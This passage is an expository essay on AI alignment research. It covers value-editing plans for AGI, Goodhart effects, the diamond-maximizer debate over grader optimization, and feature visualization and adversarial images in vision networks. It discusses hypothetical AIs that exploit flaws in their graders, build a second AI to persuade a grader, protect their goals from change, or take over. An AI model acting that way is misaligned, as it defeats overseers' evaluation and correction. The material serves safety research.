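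Equal weights do not help, because with a weight of 0.2 on each rating, the drugged world scores 22 and the varied world scores 15, the lowest of the four. In a weighted sum, a huge amount of one thing can make up for the total absence of another, so an optimizer will put all its resources into whichever rating is easiest to raise. How the concept combines its parts can matter as much as the weights, and the towns provide little evidence about either.

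Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls the tendency of strong optimizers to choose such extremes *edge instantiation*. The highest-scoring possibility often lies at the edge of what is possible, and a rule against one bad extreme tends to move the optimizer to another nearby. Suppose the designers require a friendship rating of at least 5. In another case of extremal Goodhart, an optimizer using the mostly-enjoyment score can then choose a world rated 95, 10, 5, 0, 0, which scores 58.5 and where people still live in drugged bliss with only a little friendship.

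Assuming that the table's five ratings mean something in every world is also generous. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, uses *model splintering* for cases where the features behind a concept stop fitting because the world, or someone's understanding of it, has changed. For example, it is unclear what health means for a person who runs as software on a computer, or whether friendship has increased if she makes a thousand copies of herself and they all get along. Armstrong uses *concept extrapolation* for extending a concept to such cases in the way people would want. Byrnes's 2023 plan has no step for this. The AI would extend the concepts in some way that its engineers couldn't control, and Byrnes could only hope that the result would be good.

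### How good the concept has to be

Optimism is reasonable because the plan only has to produce a future better than today's. The varied world scores about twice as high as the thriving town on every measure in the table, and an AI that could reach only the towns and the varied world would choose the varied world under all four. If the AI's concept worked more like the lowest rating than like a weighted sum, the extreme worlds would not attract it at all. Someone who loves the moon can be appalled at its destruction without defining it precisely, and Byrnes hoped that an AI would feel the same about the end of human flourishing.

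But the AI he imagined could reach far beyond the varied world. By 2025 he had also come to think that people's intuitions make the plan look safer than it is. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* points out that "human flourishing" is largely another way of saying "good". To decide whether a strange future counts as flourishing, people imagine it from several angles, notice how they feel about it, and say yes if it seems good. The concept therefore appears to extend well to new situations, but people's moral feelings are making the judgment. The AI has associations learned from human language and no human feelings to consult, so it might make mistakes that people would find surprisingly blatant.

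Byrnes considered the objection that language models already give sensible answers about whether a science-fiction scenario is good. He replied that such scenarios are not really new to the models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He compared a truly new situation to the modern world as an ancient Egyptian would see it.

One commenter was more hopeful, arguing that models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions that come from somewhere in their training. They also doubted that people get most of their morality from innate feelings. For most of history, they said, people lived alongside slaves and saw nothing wrong with it, and concern for all suffering came from culture and deliberate reasoning. An AI could learn from the same culture and perhaps extend it through reasoning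 too. This weakens the claim that an AI without human instincts has no source of moral guidance, although knowing how people argue about morality doesn't guarantee that an edited value function would be sensitive to those arguments.

Byrnes suggested several ways his agent might respond to an action that fits some associations of flourishing and clashes with others. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the confused concept with new ones, which would start with a value of zero and leave it indifferent to people. The outcome would depend on details of the code, so reading the concept would not be enough to predict it.

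Alignment researchers disagree about how bad the result would be. Some expect human extinction and a universe full of something worthless, while others expect gradual drift, philosophical mistakes, or a future that is good but falls well short of its potential. Byrnes leans toward expecting the blatant failures, partly because he thinks many moral intuitions rest on confused ideas that would not survive a better understanding of the world. He admitted that this was "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it".

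Byrnes would want a sharper concept to stay precise in every future the AI could bring about, be safe for a powerful system to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect society from other, dangerous AIs, but he knew of none that met all three conditions. He also thought advocates of natural abstractions, such as Wentworth, had overlooked a difficulty. To judge a new technology, an AI must judge the world that would exist after people adopted it, and the natural concepts for describing that world may differ from today's.

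### What Byrnes thinks now

In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes compared the 2023 plan with one that would give an AI something like human social instincts, and he saw severe problems with both. His main complaint about editing in a desire was that the AI would keep learning and finding new options long after the edit, and he could not say whether its desires would still be good by then. It also unnerved him that the AI's motives would be unlike those of any agent that has ever existed.

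*How Human-Like Do Safe AI Motivations Need to Be?* puts less weight on strangeness, arguing that an AI's motives need not resemble a person's as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. That standard is much easier to meet than having the right opinion about every possible world. However, the essay concedes that an AI that also has long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its other principles allow. Byrnes's agent would have a long-term goal, and if engineers set everything else to zero, it would have no other principles to rule out such a plan.

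By 2026 Byrnes was "much more pessimistic" about the 2023 approach than about social instincts, according to his *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. The notes describe a dilemma for both approaches. If an AI keeps updating its values from labels or rewards, it will eventually reach situations where these no longer match what people meant, and it will exploit the mismatch. If the updating stops, the AI's picture of the world will keep changing until its old values no longer mean what they did. The 2023 plan stops or nearly stops the updating. Byrnes now mostly leans toward letting it continue, partly because human societies already live that way.

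Byrnes's 2025 essay makes an argument about prediction that supports a similar conclusion. If an AI keeps learning until its desires closely match a known reward function, researchers can examine the function to work out which strategies would score well, although they will miss those that rely on technology nobody has invented. Byrnes expected the high-scoring strategies to be terrible, but people could at least think about them in advance. It is harder to predict how an AI would behave if its desires stopped updating partway.

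He makes forecasts more readily when the objective is simple. In the 2026 notes, he predicts that a powerful AI driven only by a reward for other people's pleasure, which he calls Sympathy Reward, might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. It might also kill everyone and fill the universe with *hedonium*, matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. This is the mostly-enjoyment score taken to its limit. He has never offered such a specific forecast for flourishing, which includes pleasure along with much else.

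Even the parts of flourishing, such as freedom, may stop making sense to a smarter AI. In everyday thinking, people act freely when their choices begin with them, and are manipulated when the choices really begin with someone else. Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026) that this idea depends on treating a person's will as a cause with no causes of its own. An AI that could predict exactly how each piece of news would change someone's desires would find no clear line between advising them and manipulating them, because even a plain fact can change what a person wants. The freedom column in the table would then have no definite numbers.

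Byrnes's favourite plan in the 2026 notes is an AI that strongly wants to work out the truth about the dangers of superintelligence and explain it to people, who would then decide what to do. He hates this plan and expects it to fail, but likes the alternatives even less. The plan would still require reading concepts inside a network. To give the AI humanlike social drives, he leans toward letting it watch people and then having programmers find and label its concepts of human emotions. He leaves open whether and how they should update those labels as the AI learns more.

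## The diamond example: does an agent search for flaws in its own goal?

As a test problem, researchers at MIRI asked how anyone could build an AI that reliably makes as much diamond as possible, even with unlimited computing power. They chose diamond because it is easy to define. It is carbon in a particular crystal arrangement, and people rarely argue about whether a stone is a diamond. Human flourishing is harder to define, so when people disagree about what an AI pursuing it would do, it is hard to tell whether they disagree about the concept or about the AI.

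The debate is about whether a hypothetical agent with a concept of diamond would look for mistakes in that concept under strong optimization. Nobody has built such an agent or read a diamond objective from inside a network.

### Aiming at the grade

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this depends on what exactly the agent is trying to get. Many proposals for safe AI have two parts. An *actor* proposes plans, and a *grader* rates them, for example by predicting how many diamonds each plan would produce. The actor looks for

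p* = argmax Grader(p)

which means the plan p with the highest grade. Turner calls this *grader optimization* when a high grade is the main or only thing the actor is trying to achieve. The grader can be a person, a separate network or a formula in the agent's own head. The actor doesn't have to tamper with it physically, because it only needs to find a plan that the grader overrates. Such a plan is an adversarial input, and an actor that wants only high grades will prefer it to an honest diamond plan with a lower grade.

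The number of possible plans makes this likely. If an agent can take any of 10 actions at each step, there are 10^20 plans of 20 steps. Suppose the best real diamond plan gets a grade of 9, and the grader mistakenly gives 1,000 to one plan in a trillion. Then 100 million plans are overrated, and a search through every plan will choose one of them. With 30 steps, there are 10^18 overrated plans.

Turner treats this as a severe case of the *optimizer's curse*, in which the highest-rated option tends to be overrated, as in regressional Goodhart. The usual remedy, discounting very high ratings, relies on an estimate of how large the errors are, and a wide enough search will also find the places where that estimate is wrong.

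Choosing at random among all plans above some high grade might not help either. Suppose plans last 100 steps, with ten possible actions at each step, and one way to fool the grader requires a specific action at every step, so only one plan does it. If the agent could instead use 60 steps to build a second AI that persuades the grader, it could take any action in the other 40, which gives 10^40 different plans. A random choice among all these plans would almost certainly pick one that builds the second AI, which could be far more dangerous than the original trick.

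One grader Turner considered was the agent's own learned concept of diamond. He argued that if a plan's grade is how strongly this concept activates when the agent imagines the plan's results, a search over all plans will find objects that activate the concept more strongly than diamonds do.

Another was a group of enhanced humans who think about each plan for 5,000 years. Wei Dai, a commenter, said he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI helpers, then refuse to look at the plan if he still felt unsure. Turner replied that this would fail unless the whole procedure gave a sound grade to every possible plan. Turner was about 95 percent confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 percent confident that nobody would even if the grader was reasonably smarter than the actor.

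### The mother and her two possible children

Turner's alternative is an agent that values diamonds themselves. He explained it with a parable about a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. She can make him care about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well (Turner calls this son evaluation-child), or about actually working hard and behaving well (value-child).

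At first they act alike. Then evaluation-child, who chooses plans using a mental model of his mother, notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher. Plans that put him near the teacher get slightly higher ratings, so he shifts some effort from schoolwork to being around the teacher. Much later, when he is far more intelligent, he discovers that if he writes a strange sequence of symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees, his model of her returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

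Value-child has no reason to look for the symbols. If he considers fooling his own judgment, he predicts that he would believe he was working hard while doing nothing, and he rejects the plan because he wants to work hard. Byrnes's argument about the moon and the paper circle uses the same reasoning.

Turner also described how such a value might affect a child's thinking before he has a plan. On his first day at school, value-child hears his friends discussing a video game and predicts that he will daydream about it in math class. He wants to work hard, so he dislikes this prediction, starts thinking about how to get away, and asks one of his friends about the homework. He never lists every possible morning and ranks them. The value influences what he notices and which plans he thinks of, as well as which plan he prefers.

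Value-child can still make terrible mistakes. In one example put to Turner, value-child reads about brain surgery, overestimates how much it would improve his work habits and asks a friend to operate on him. Turner agreed that this could happen. He claimed only that value-child isn't looking for such errors and would avoid them if he could.

Wei Dai thought that accidents might be common enough to matter. People get scammed, join cults and invent destructive ideologies, even though each person considers only a few plans. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, and so come across as many dangerous ideas. Turner answered that other people had deliberately made many of those ideas persuasive, but he accepted that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had assumed. The value-child example therefore shows that an agent that doesn't seek out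 flaws in its own judgment will find fewer of them than one that does, but it doesn't rule out the agent still finding too many.

### A sound method with the wrong value

Rohin Shah's main objection was that Turner had compared a flawed grader with a perfectly instilled value. A mother could easily produce "almost-value-child", who has come to value difficulty itself, so he keeps signing up for tougher classes and his marks keep falling. Similarly, an AI could learn the wrong value without fooling itself. Engineers might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the AI for making them. Or they might reward it for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks" when its plan happened to produce diamonds, and much later find the universe filled with clear quartz.

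Turner replied that values can be imperfect without causing disaster. Someone who loves pink diamonds and someone who loves white ones would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent. But a grader can fail because it badly overrates a single plan. Shah agreed that losing a small part of a value need not be catastrophic, but he worried that the AI might learn a different value in the first place. He also thought an imperfect grader could be safe if the actor couldn't exploit its errors.

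A correct reading of the objective answers part of Shah's objection, because researchers could discover that the AI valued transparent rocks and predict the quartz. They would have more trouble with his next example, in which the AI does value diamonds. It can save energy by letting some impurities into the crystals, and it runs so many factories that even a 0.001 percent saving is enormous, so it thinks hard about how impure a diamond can be. Shah asked how this differed from searching for errors in its concept of a diamond.

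A commenter who sided with Turner answered that the AI would try to protect its concept, and might accept 99.9 percent purity only after finding a way to stop itself from lowering the standard again. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that the AI would tolerate roughly the level of impurity it had known about when it first learned the concept. This seems plausible, but neither side could say where the limit would end up, and a read-out that recognizes ordinary diamonds would not reveal it.

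The two eventually agreed on much of the problem's structure. To make grader optimization safe, engineers must get the actor to care about the grade and also build a grader it can't exploit, whereas for an AI that values diamonds, they only need to get it to care about diamonds. Shah suspected that instilling the right value would also require a robust grader, because engineers must reward plans for the right reasons and so must evaluate them accurately. He called this argument loose and conceded that an 80 percent solution might be good enough for instilling values, while a grader needed more than 99 percent. The commenter still found instilling values more promising, and Shah still thought it unclear whether it was.

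### Where the plans come from

An agent that values diamonds must still evaluate plans, because it needs some way to tell good ones from bad ones. One commenter thought that human brains choose plans more or less by optimizing a grader's output, and that no artificial general intelligence could feasibly avoid doing the same. Turner disagreed, arguing that someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluation, but would be a grader optimizer only if his sole aim were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

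The distinction became less clear when Turner wrote out how his preferred agent might work. The agent starts with a plan, samples possible changes to it, predicts their consequences and keeps the changes that its diamond value rates higher. Shah said this looked like an ordinary search for a high score, and asked what would have to change to make it a grader optimizer.

Turner answered that the two agents would sample different changes. An agent rewarded for getting high grades would have learned tricks for getting them, so it might well propose studying how the grader works. An agent rewarded for reaching diamonds would mostly propose things related to diamonds. It might stumble on a plan that fooled its own evaluation, but it would have no practice in looking for one.

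Shah accepted that training could affect proposals in this way, but said that Turner would then have to explain what training had rewarded, which Turner's description of the agent's motives left out. Shah never found a definition of grader optimization that included the AI designs Turner criticized and excluded the one he recommended. This suggests that we can predict little about how an AI will behave from whether its design is labeled grader optimization.

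Wei Dai argued that an AI using a narrow search might lose in economic competition to one that tries to find the best plan, so its developers would be under pressure to widen the search. Turner thought the AI with the wider search would be at a disadvantage because it would waste effort defending its evaluation against plans that a sensible agent would never consider. The argument doesn't establish how wide a search can become before accidental errors are as serious as deliberate ones.

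### Whether the concept would last

Turner also described how engineers might train an AI to value diamonds. They would start with a network that had learned about the world from a large amount of data, then teach it to control a robot by imitating people. Next they would reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects that weren't diamonds. Later they would put diamonds at the end of harder tasks, such as chess games and mazes. He expected the AI to develop many *shards*, his term for learned influences that affect decisions when particular situations activate them. He predicted a strong shard for diamonds and others for gaining power, playing games and winning approval.

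Eventually the AI would understand its own training. It would predict that losing its interest in diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds, so it would try to protect that interest. In Turner's story the AI then takes over and kills everyone, which he treated as acceptable for the exercise because it tested only whether engineers could make the AI produce lots of diamonds. With no competitors left, the AI would go on improving itself, and its shards would reach a lasting compromise with diamonds at the center. Turner did not expect it to produce as many diamonds as possible, and he thought a pure diamond maximizer would be a very unnatural kind of agent.

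One commenter thought the training would probably fail earlier. If people sometimes mislabel an object as a diamond, a concept of "whatever the labellers reward" fits the training data better than the concept of diamond, so training will reinforce it more. The AI could learn this concept by picking up a simple pattern in the labellers' mistakes, without modelling them in detail. Turner thought occasional mistakes would only weaken the diamond shard. A good interpretability reading might show, before the AI became dangerous, which concept it had learned.

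Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that even a good start would last. In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, he argued that training an AI around diamonds would not make it intelligent, and that harder tasks would also reinforce other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The AI might also come to value glittering things, stylishly cut stones or being near diamonds. Its goals after reflection would depend on how it resolved the conflicts between these values.

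Soares illustrated this with human values. Most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, a person might decide to care more about distant victims or less about nearby ones, and their present feelings don't determine which. Soares expected an AI that reflected on its goal to end up filling the universe with something other than diamond.

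Turner responded that an AI that made decisions mainly based on how many diamonds they produced would reject any compromise that produced no diamonds. He expected shards that merely competed for resources to trade with each other. For example, one kind of comet might be suited to making staples and another to making diamonds. He agreed that a shard in direct conflict with stronger ones might disappear.

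Another commenter on *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* thought that the shards most closely tied to reflection would have an advantage. A person may feel an urge to eat ice cream whenever they see it without believing that eating it is morally valuable, and on reflection may plan around the urge. An AI could come to treat its desire for diamonds the same way. Turner's argument depends on the diamond shard still being powerful when the AI starts to reshape itself, which is one of the things Soares doubted.

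Commenters also argued about whether human history supports either side. One pointed out that people still have children even though evolution gave them separate desires, such as for sex and for their children's safety, rather than a single desire to spread their genes. Another replied that richer and better-educated people tend to have fewer children, and that birth rates below replacement lead toward zero descendants over many generations. The first commenter answered that some people still want large families. The example therefore gives some reason to doubt that a trained-in goal always vanishes, but little reason to expect it to remain dominant.

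New physics could cause a related problem. An AI might learn to recognize diamonds as arrangements of carbon atoms, then adopt a theory in which atoms are no longer basic objects. One commenter on Soares's critique was optimistic because a better theory usually contains the old one as an approximation, much as relativistic quantum theory contains Newton's physics at large scales and low speeds. The AI could therefore work out where ordinary diamonds fit in the new theory. When the same commenter tried to specify the amount of diamond precisely, they had to account for carbon isotopes, flaws in the crystal, the edges of stones and the reference frame for measuring "now". The AI may find ordinary diamonds in the new theory fairly easily but have much more trouble deciding whether strange materials that only the new theory reveals count as diamond. A strong optimizer could have reason to make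 those materials.

### The same read-out in two agents

Suppose engineers have a perfect read-out of an AI's concept of diamond, and they score each plan by how strongly the concept activates when the AI imagines the plan's results. A plan to build a factory that makes a thousand tonnes of diamond scores 9. A plan to cover a plain with patterned glass makes no diamond but scores 14, because the glass's facets activate the concept more strongly than diamonds do.

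If an AI searches all plans for the highest activation, it will choose the glass over the factory. People who knew only that the AI's target was its concept of diamond would probably predict the factory, but they might find the glass in advance if they searched for inputs with high read-out scores, as researchers do when they look for images that fool a classifier.

Suppose a second AI has the same concept with the same activations, but the concept mainly influences which plans the AI thinks of. In training, thoughts about carbon, presses and furnaces led to diamonds, so the AI usually thinks of plans involving those materials and tools. Suppose also that each proposal has a one-in-a-million chance of being the glass plan. If the AI compares 10 proposals per decision, it will come across the glass plan about once in 100,000 decisions, but if it compares 10 million, it will almost certainly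 come across it in any given decision.

What it does then depends on how it forms its preferences. If it simply picks the plan with the highest activation, it will choose the glass just as the first AI did, and giving it more computing power will have changed its behavior without changing its target. If its wider knowledge also affects the choice, it can notice that the glass isn't made of carbon and reject the plan. The first AI might also know that glass isn't diamond, but that knowledge doesn't affect which plan it chooses.

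To predict which outcome will occur, researchers would therefore need to know what the AI compares when it chooses, whether other knowledge can overrule a high activation, how the AI generates proposals, and how many it considers. They would also need to know whether training rewarded diamonds or high activations, because if it rewarded activations, the chance of proposing something like the glass could be much higher than one in a million. And they would need some idea of whether the AI will change any of this as it learns and reflects.

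Researchers could test some of these points directly by inserting the glass plan among the AI's proposals. If the AI chooses the glass, its way of choosing is vulnerable, even if it would rarely think of that plan itself. If it rejects the glass, they can look for the activations responsible and check whether suppressing them reverses the choice. Byrnes's value edit would need the same test, because an AI that scores thoughts only by how prominent flourishing is in them might have nothing left that could overrule a high score.

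## Images that maximize a concept in a vision network

The agents in the last two sections are hypothetical, but researchers can try a small version of the same exercise on a real network. They take a unit in an image-recognition network that represents a concept, such as "banana", and search for the image that activates it most. The search can cover any grid of pixels, and people can judge the result by looking at it.

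The network only labels pictures, and the researchers supply the optimizer that searches for images maximizing a concept such as "banana". They don't always have to find the concept inside the network, because an image classifier has one output unit for each label its developers chose. The experiment therefore tests only which images score highly on a learned concept far outside its training range, not what drives a system's behaviour.

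### The procedure

Researchers call the method *activation maximization*. It usually starts from a picture of random noise. A program computes the unit's activation and its *gradient*, which lists how much the activation would rise if each pixel value went up slightly. The program then changes every pixel a little in the direction that helps, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Most versions also subtract a penalty for pictures that look unnatural, so the goal is

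x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

where x is the picture, a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is the penalty, or *regularizer*, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Each step replaces x with x + η(∇a(x) − λ∇R(x)), where ∇ means the gradient and η is the size of the step.

The choice of a(x) already affects the result. A classifier first computes a *logit* for each label, which measures the evidence for it, and then converts the logits z into probabilities:

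p(banana) = e^(z_banana) / Σ e^(z_k)

Suppose a network has three labels, including "banana", and each has a logit of 2 and therefore a probability of one third. A search could raise the probability of "banana" to 99.8 percent by pushing the other two logits down to −5 and leaving the banana logit at 2, with no more evidence for a banana than before. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) got better-looking pictures by maximizing logits than by maximizing probabilities. The search's ability to raise a probability by lowering other logits may be the reason, although they suggest that probabilities may just be harder to optimize.

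### Near-certain nonsense

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for pictures that a network would classify with high confidence, and hoped that people would recognize them. They used AlexNet, an image classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs with 1,000 labels, and a smaller network that classifies handwritten digits. They mainly used an evolutionary search, which makes random changes to pictures and keeps the highest-scoring one found so far for each label. One version of the search changed individual pixels, and the other changed a formula that turns each pixel's position into a colour, which tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns.

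| Network | What the search changed | Rounds of search | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | Formulas | 200 | 99.99% |
| Photographs | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Photographs | Formulas | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The digit pictures looked nothing like handwritten digits. AlexNet was harder to fool, but for 45 of its 1,000 labels, the pixel search still found pictures resembling television static that it classified with at least 99 percent confidence. When Nguyen and colleagues followed the gradient instead, they reached 99.99 percent with mostly unrecognizable pictures. These figures are probabilities, which depend on how a label's logit compares with the other 999, so static classified as "lion" could still have a lower lion logit than a photograph of a lion.

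The formulas could have produced recognizable pictures. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already bred some from formulas of this kind by repeatedly selecting the pictures they liked, and AlexNet's first guess was often close to the name the breeder had chosen. When the same kind of search selected for the network's confidence instead, the pictures were mostly unrecognizable.

Many of the patterned pictures made some sense to people who knew the label. The starfish picture had orange on blue, the baseball had red stitching on white, and the remote control had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search needs to produce only the features that set a label apart from the others, not everything that a typical example has. Repeating a feature can also raise the network's confidence, which fell slightly for many of the pictures when they removed some of the repeated elements.

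Their main explanation is that a classifier learns p(label | picture), which divides all possible pictures among the labels. The region it assigns to "starfish" can be much larger than the region that photographs of starfish occupy, and its confidence can be very high for pictures far from the region's boundary. A model that also learned p(picture), the probability that a picture would occur, could lower its confidence for bizarre pictures. In 2014, such models were not yet good enough to test this on photographs.

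The large number of pixels makes such errors easier to find. A colour picture of 227 by 227 pixels contains 154,587 numbers. Suppose a unit's activation is a weighted sum of them, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If each number randomly goes up or down by 0.01, the activation typically changes by about 0.04. If each number instead changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation, the activation rises by about 15.5, although both changes look like the same faint speckle. Sören Mind (2017) made a similar point about an AI that can adjust its input to raise a network's estimate of some high-level feature. He called this the standard problem of adversarial examples and noted that it requires an input with many dimensions.

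Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix the networks by adding the fooling pictures to the training data under a new label. After fifteen rounds, the digit network was as easy to fool as before. For the photograph network, one round cut the median confidence in fooling pictures from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder images under the new label, so it had partly learned to detect pictures made from formulas, whether or not they showed something recognizable.

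Checking one network against another helps only partly, because they share some errors. Two photo classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to about 64 percent of the pictures evolved to fool one of them, though both were more than 99 percent confident about only 6 percent of the pictures. A search that maximized the average confidence of three networks with different designs still found pictures that scored at least 90 percent for 231 labels.

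### Dumbbells with arms

Maximizing a concept can also show that the network's version of it includes too much. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, searched for the pictures that a Google network most strongly classified as various objects. Starting from noise worked poorly by itself, but it worked better when they required the picture to share some statistics with natural images, such as neighbouring pixels having similar values. The pictures for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but all with muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

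Ordinary tests could easily miss that an arm raises the dumbbell score. Suppose a bar with weights adds 6 to the dumbbell logit, an arm adds 2, and the network labels anything above 5 a dumbbell. It would correctly accept a dumbbell on the floor, which scores 6, and reject an arm alone, which scores 2. But a dumbbell with an arm scores 8, so a search for the highest-scoring image would add the arm. An AI that filled a warehouse to maximize this logit would have a reason to attach arms to its dumbbells.

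The search produced a useful prediction here because it revealed a feature that the researchers hadn't thought to test. If every training photograph of a dumbbell includes an arm, the photographs can't show whether the arm contributes to the network's response. Olah and colleagues give this as a main reason to use optimization, which can separate what causes an activation from what usually accompanies the cause. Researchers could then test the prediction by editing the arm out of real photographs and checking whether the dumbbell logit falls.

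### What regularizers add

Later work made the pictures much easier to recognize. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new regularizers for this purpose. Olah and colleagues sorted the approaches into three families.

One family of methods penalizes fine-grained noise, for example by adding up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A strip of eleven pixels that alternates between 0 and 10 gets a penalty of 1,000, while a smooth ramp from 0 to 10 gets 10. A single sharp edge between 0 and 10 gets 100, so the penalty also discourages the edges that real objects have.

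Another family of methods shifts, rotates or resizes the picture slightly before each step, so that a pattern that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place stops helping. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps for most of their pictures, with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and resizing of up to 5 percent.

The third family uses a separate model that has learned what natural pictures look like to limit the search to plausible pictures. This gives the most realistic results, but it may be unclear how much of a picture came from the network under study and how much from the added model. If the dumbbell pictures had been made this way, the arms might have come from what the added model had learned about gyms.

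A regularized picture can therefore help explain how a network handles photographs without showing what an unrestricted optimizer would choose. An AI acting in the world would also face restrictions, because it would have to make real objects instead of setting individual pixels. But nobody has shown that these restrictions resemble the ones researchers add to make pictures legible. For example, a household robot couldn't easily rearrange a kitchen to look like pixel noise, but it could print the noise and hold it up to its camera.

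Even a clear picture can suggest the wrong concept. Olah and colleagues describe a single optimized picture that suggested a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimized several pictures at once, rewarding differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mostly detected fur. Real photographs supported this, and the unit even responded to a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, so it didn't correspond to any single concept people would name.

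*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) warns more generally that these visualizations can be unreliable. For example, a network could process photographs in one group of units and synthetic pictures in another, with a final unit that passes on the result from whichever group is active. The final unit might recognize dogs in every photograph, even though the picture that activated it most showed a teapot. Researchers would learn very little from that picture about how the network recognizes dogs, but it would still correctly show what an optimizer would choose if it could create any picture.

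### Networks with recognizable maxima

*Adversarial training* changes the classifier instead of the search. For each training photograph, an algorithm finds a small change to the pixels that does as much damage as possible, and the classifier then learns to label the changed photograph correctly. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that minimize the average of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ no larger than ε

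where L measures the classifier's error on a photograph x with the correct label y.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar et al. (2019) took a classifier trained in this way, which had learned only to label pictures, and used its gradient to adjust images so that a chosen label scored higher. This was enough to create pictures of a chosen object, fill in missing areas, turn one kind of object into another and sharpen low-resolution images, all without a separate image generator.

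The weighted sum from earlier suggests why this might work. If each pixel value can change by at most ε, the weighted sum can change by at most ε times the total of the weights' absolute values. Training against such changes keeps that total small, so the unit can't depend on thousands of faint cues and has to respond to changes large enough to see. Real networks are more complicated, and *MAGIC* (2022) describes two competing explanations from other researchers. One is that adversarial training teaches higher-level features, and the other is that it keeps the gradients closer to the range of natural pictures.

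Other researchers have found the same advantage when a classifier guides an image generator. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) compared pictures made from the same random starting point and for the same label, and those guided by an adversarially trained classifier were better than those guided by an ordinary one.

This is good evidence that researchers can make a concept's maximum more sensible, but the training covers only small changes to photographs and guarantees nothing about images far from all of them. The training also depends on knowing which changes shouldn't affect the label. Adding faint speckle to a photograph of a lion doesn't change what it shows, but a small change to a society, such as taking away one right, could make it much worse. To train a concept of human flourishing this way, someone would have to say which small changes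 are harmless.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) produces natural-looking pictures from an ordinary model by optimizing them at several resolutions at once. Earlier experiments with OpenAI's CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, searched the pictures a separate generator could produce.

A simplified example shows why using several resolutions helps. Suppose a picture is the sum of a coarse grid and a fine one, and each coarse square covers 256 pixels. The gradient for a square is the sum of the gradients for its pixels. If brightening any of the 256 pixels would increase the objective, with a gradient of 1 each, the square's gradient is 256. If half have a gradient of 1 and half have −1, as in a checkerboard, it is 0. The coarse grid therefore makes broad shapes grow quickly but does not amplify speckle.

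In this version, the search can still reach every picture it could before, because the fine grid alone can produce any of them. The picture with the highest activation is also the same, but the search is less likely to find it. So a model that gives noise under one search may contain a good deal of information about what a lion looks like, and a different search can reveal it. As in the diamond example, researchers who want to predict which picture an optimizer will produce need to know how it searches as well as what it maximizes.

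### Are learned concepts fragile?

In *but exactly how complex and fragile*, AI risk researcher Katja Grace used faces to question a common argument about human values. The argument is that people can't fully describe the future they want, and that getting the description even slightly wrong would lose nearly everything of value. The usual examples are descriptions that leave out consciousness, or the fact that people get bored. Grace compared this to describing a face and forgetting that it has nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces rarely makes such mistakes, and she expected its imperfect model of a face to seem very facelike "(most of the time)". Similarly, she thought a system that learned about human flourishing from many scenarios would get much closer to it than a written definition would.

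Modern image generators support her claim about typical examples, since they produce convincing faces with all the usual parts. Critics replied that a typical face is too easy a test. A generator samples from the kinds of pictures it has learned, but an AI that ranks possible futures and picks the best one works more like Nguyen's search, so the fair comparison would be with the picture that gets the highest possible face score.

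Grace's defenders answered that nobody has to use a learned concept in that way. Good image generators combine a sense of which pictures are plausible with a preference for the requested subject, and an AI could choose plans similarly. A simple version of such a system would prefer pictures with a high value of

log p(x) + βs(x)

where p(x) is how likely the picture is to occur, s(x) is its face score, and β sets how much the score counts. In this invented example, plausibility means log p(x) relative to an ordinary photograph:

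| Picture | Face score | Plausibility | Total if β = 1 | Total if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a face | 8 | 0 | 8 | 80 |
| Excellent portrait in an entirely new style | 12 | −25 | −13 | 95 |
| Meaningless pattern | 14 | −30 | −16 | 110 |

The ordinary photograph scores highest when β is below 5, and the meaningless pattern scores highest when β is above 5. The new portrait never does. The defenders are right that a preference for plausible pictures can exclude the pattern, but here it also excludes anything both unfamiliar and good. One critic made this objection to using the method for planning, because most very good futures would also look strange today. The quantilizer has a similar limitation, since it rarely finds plans that people would almost never think of.

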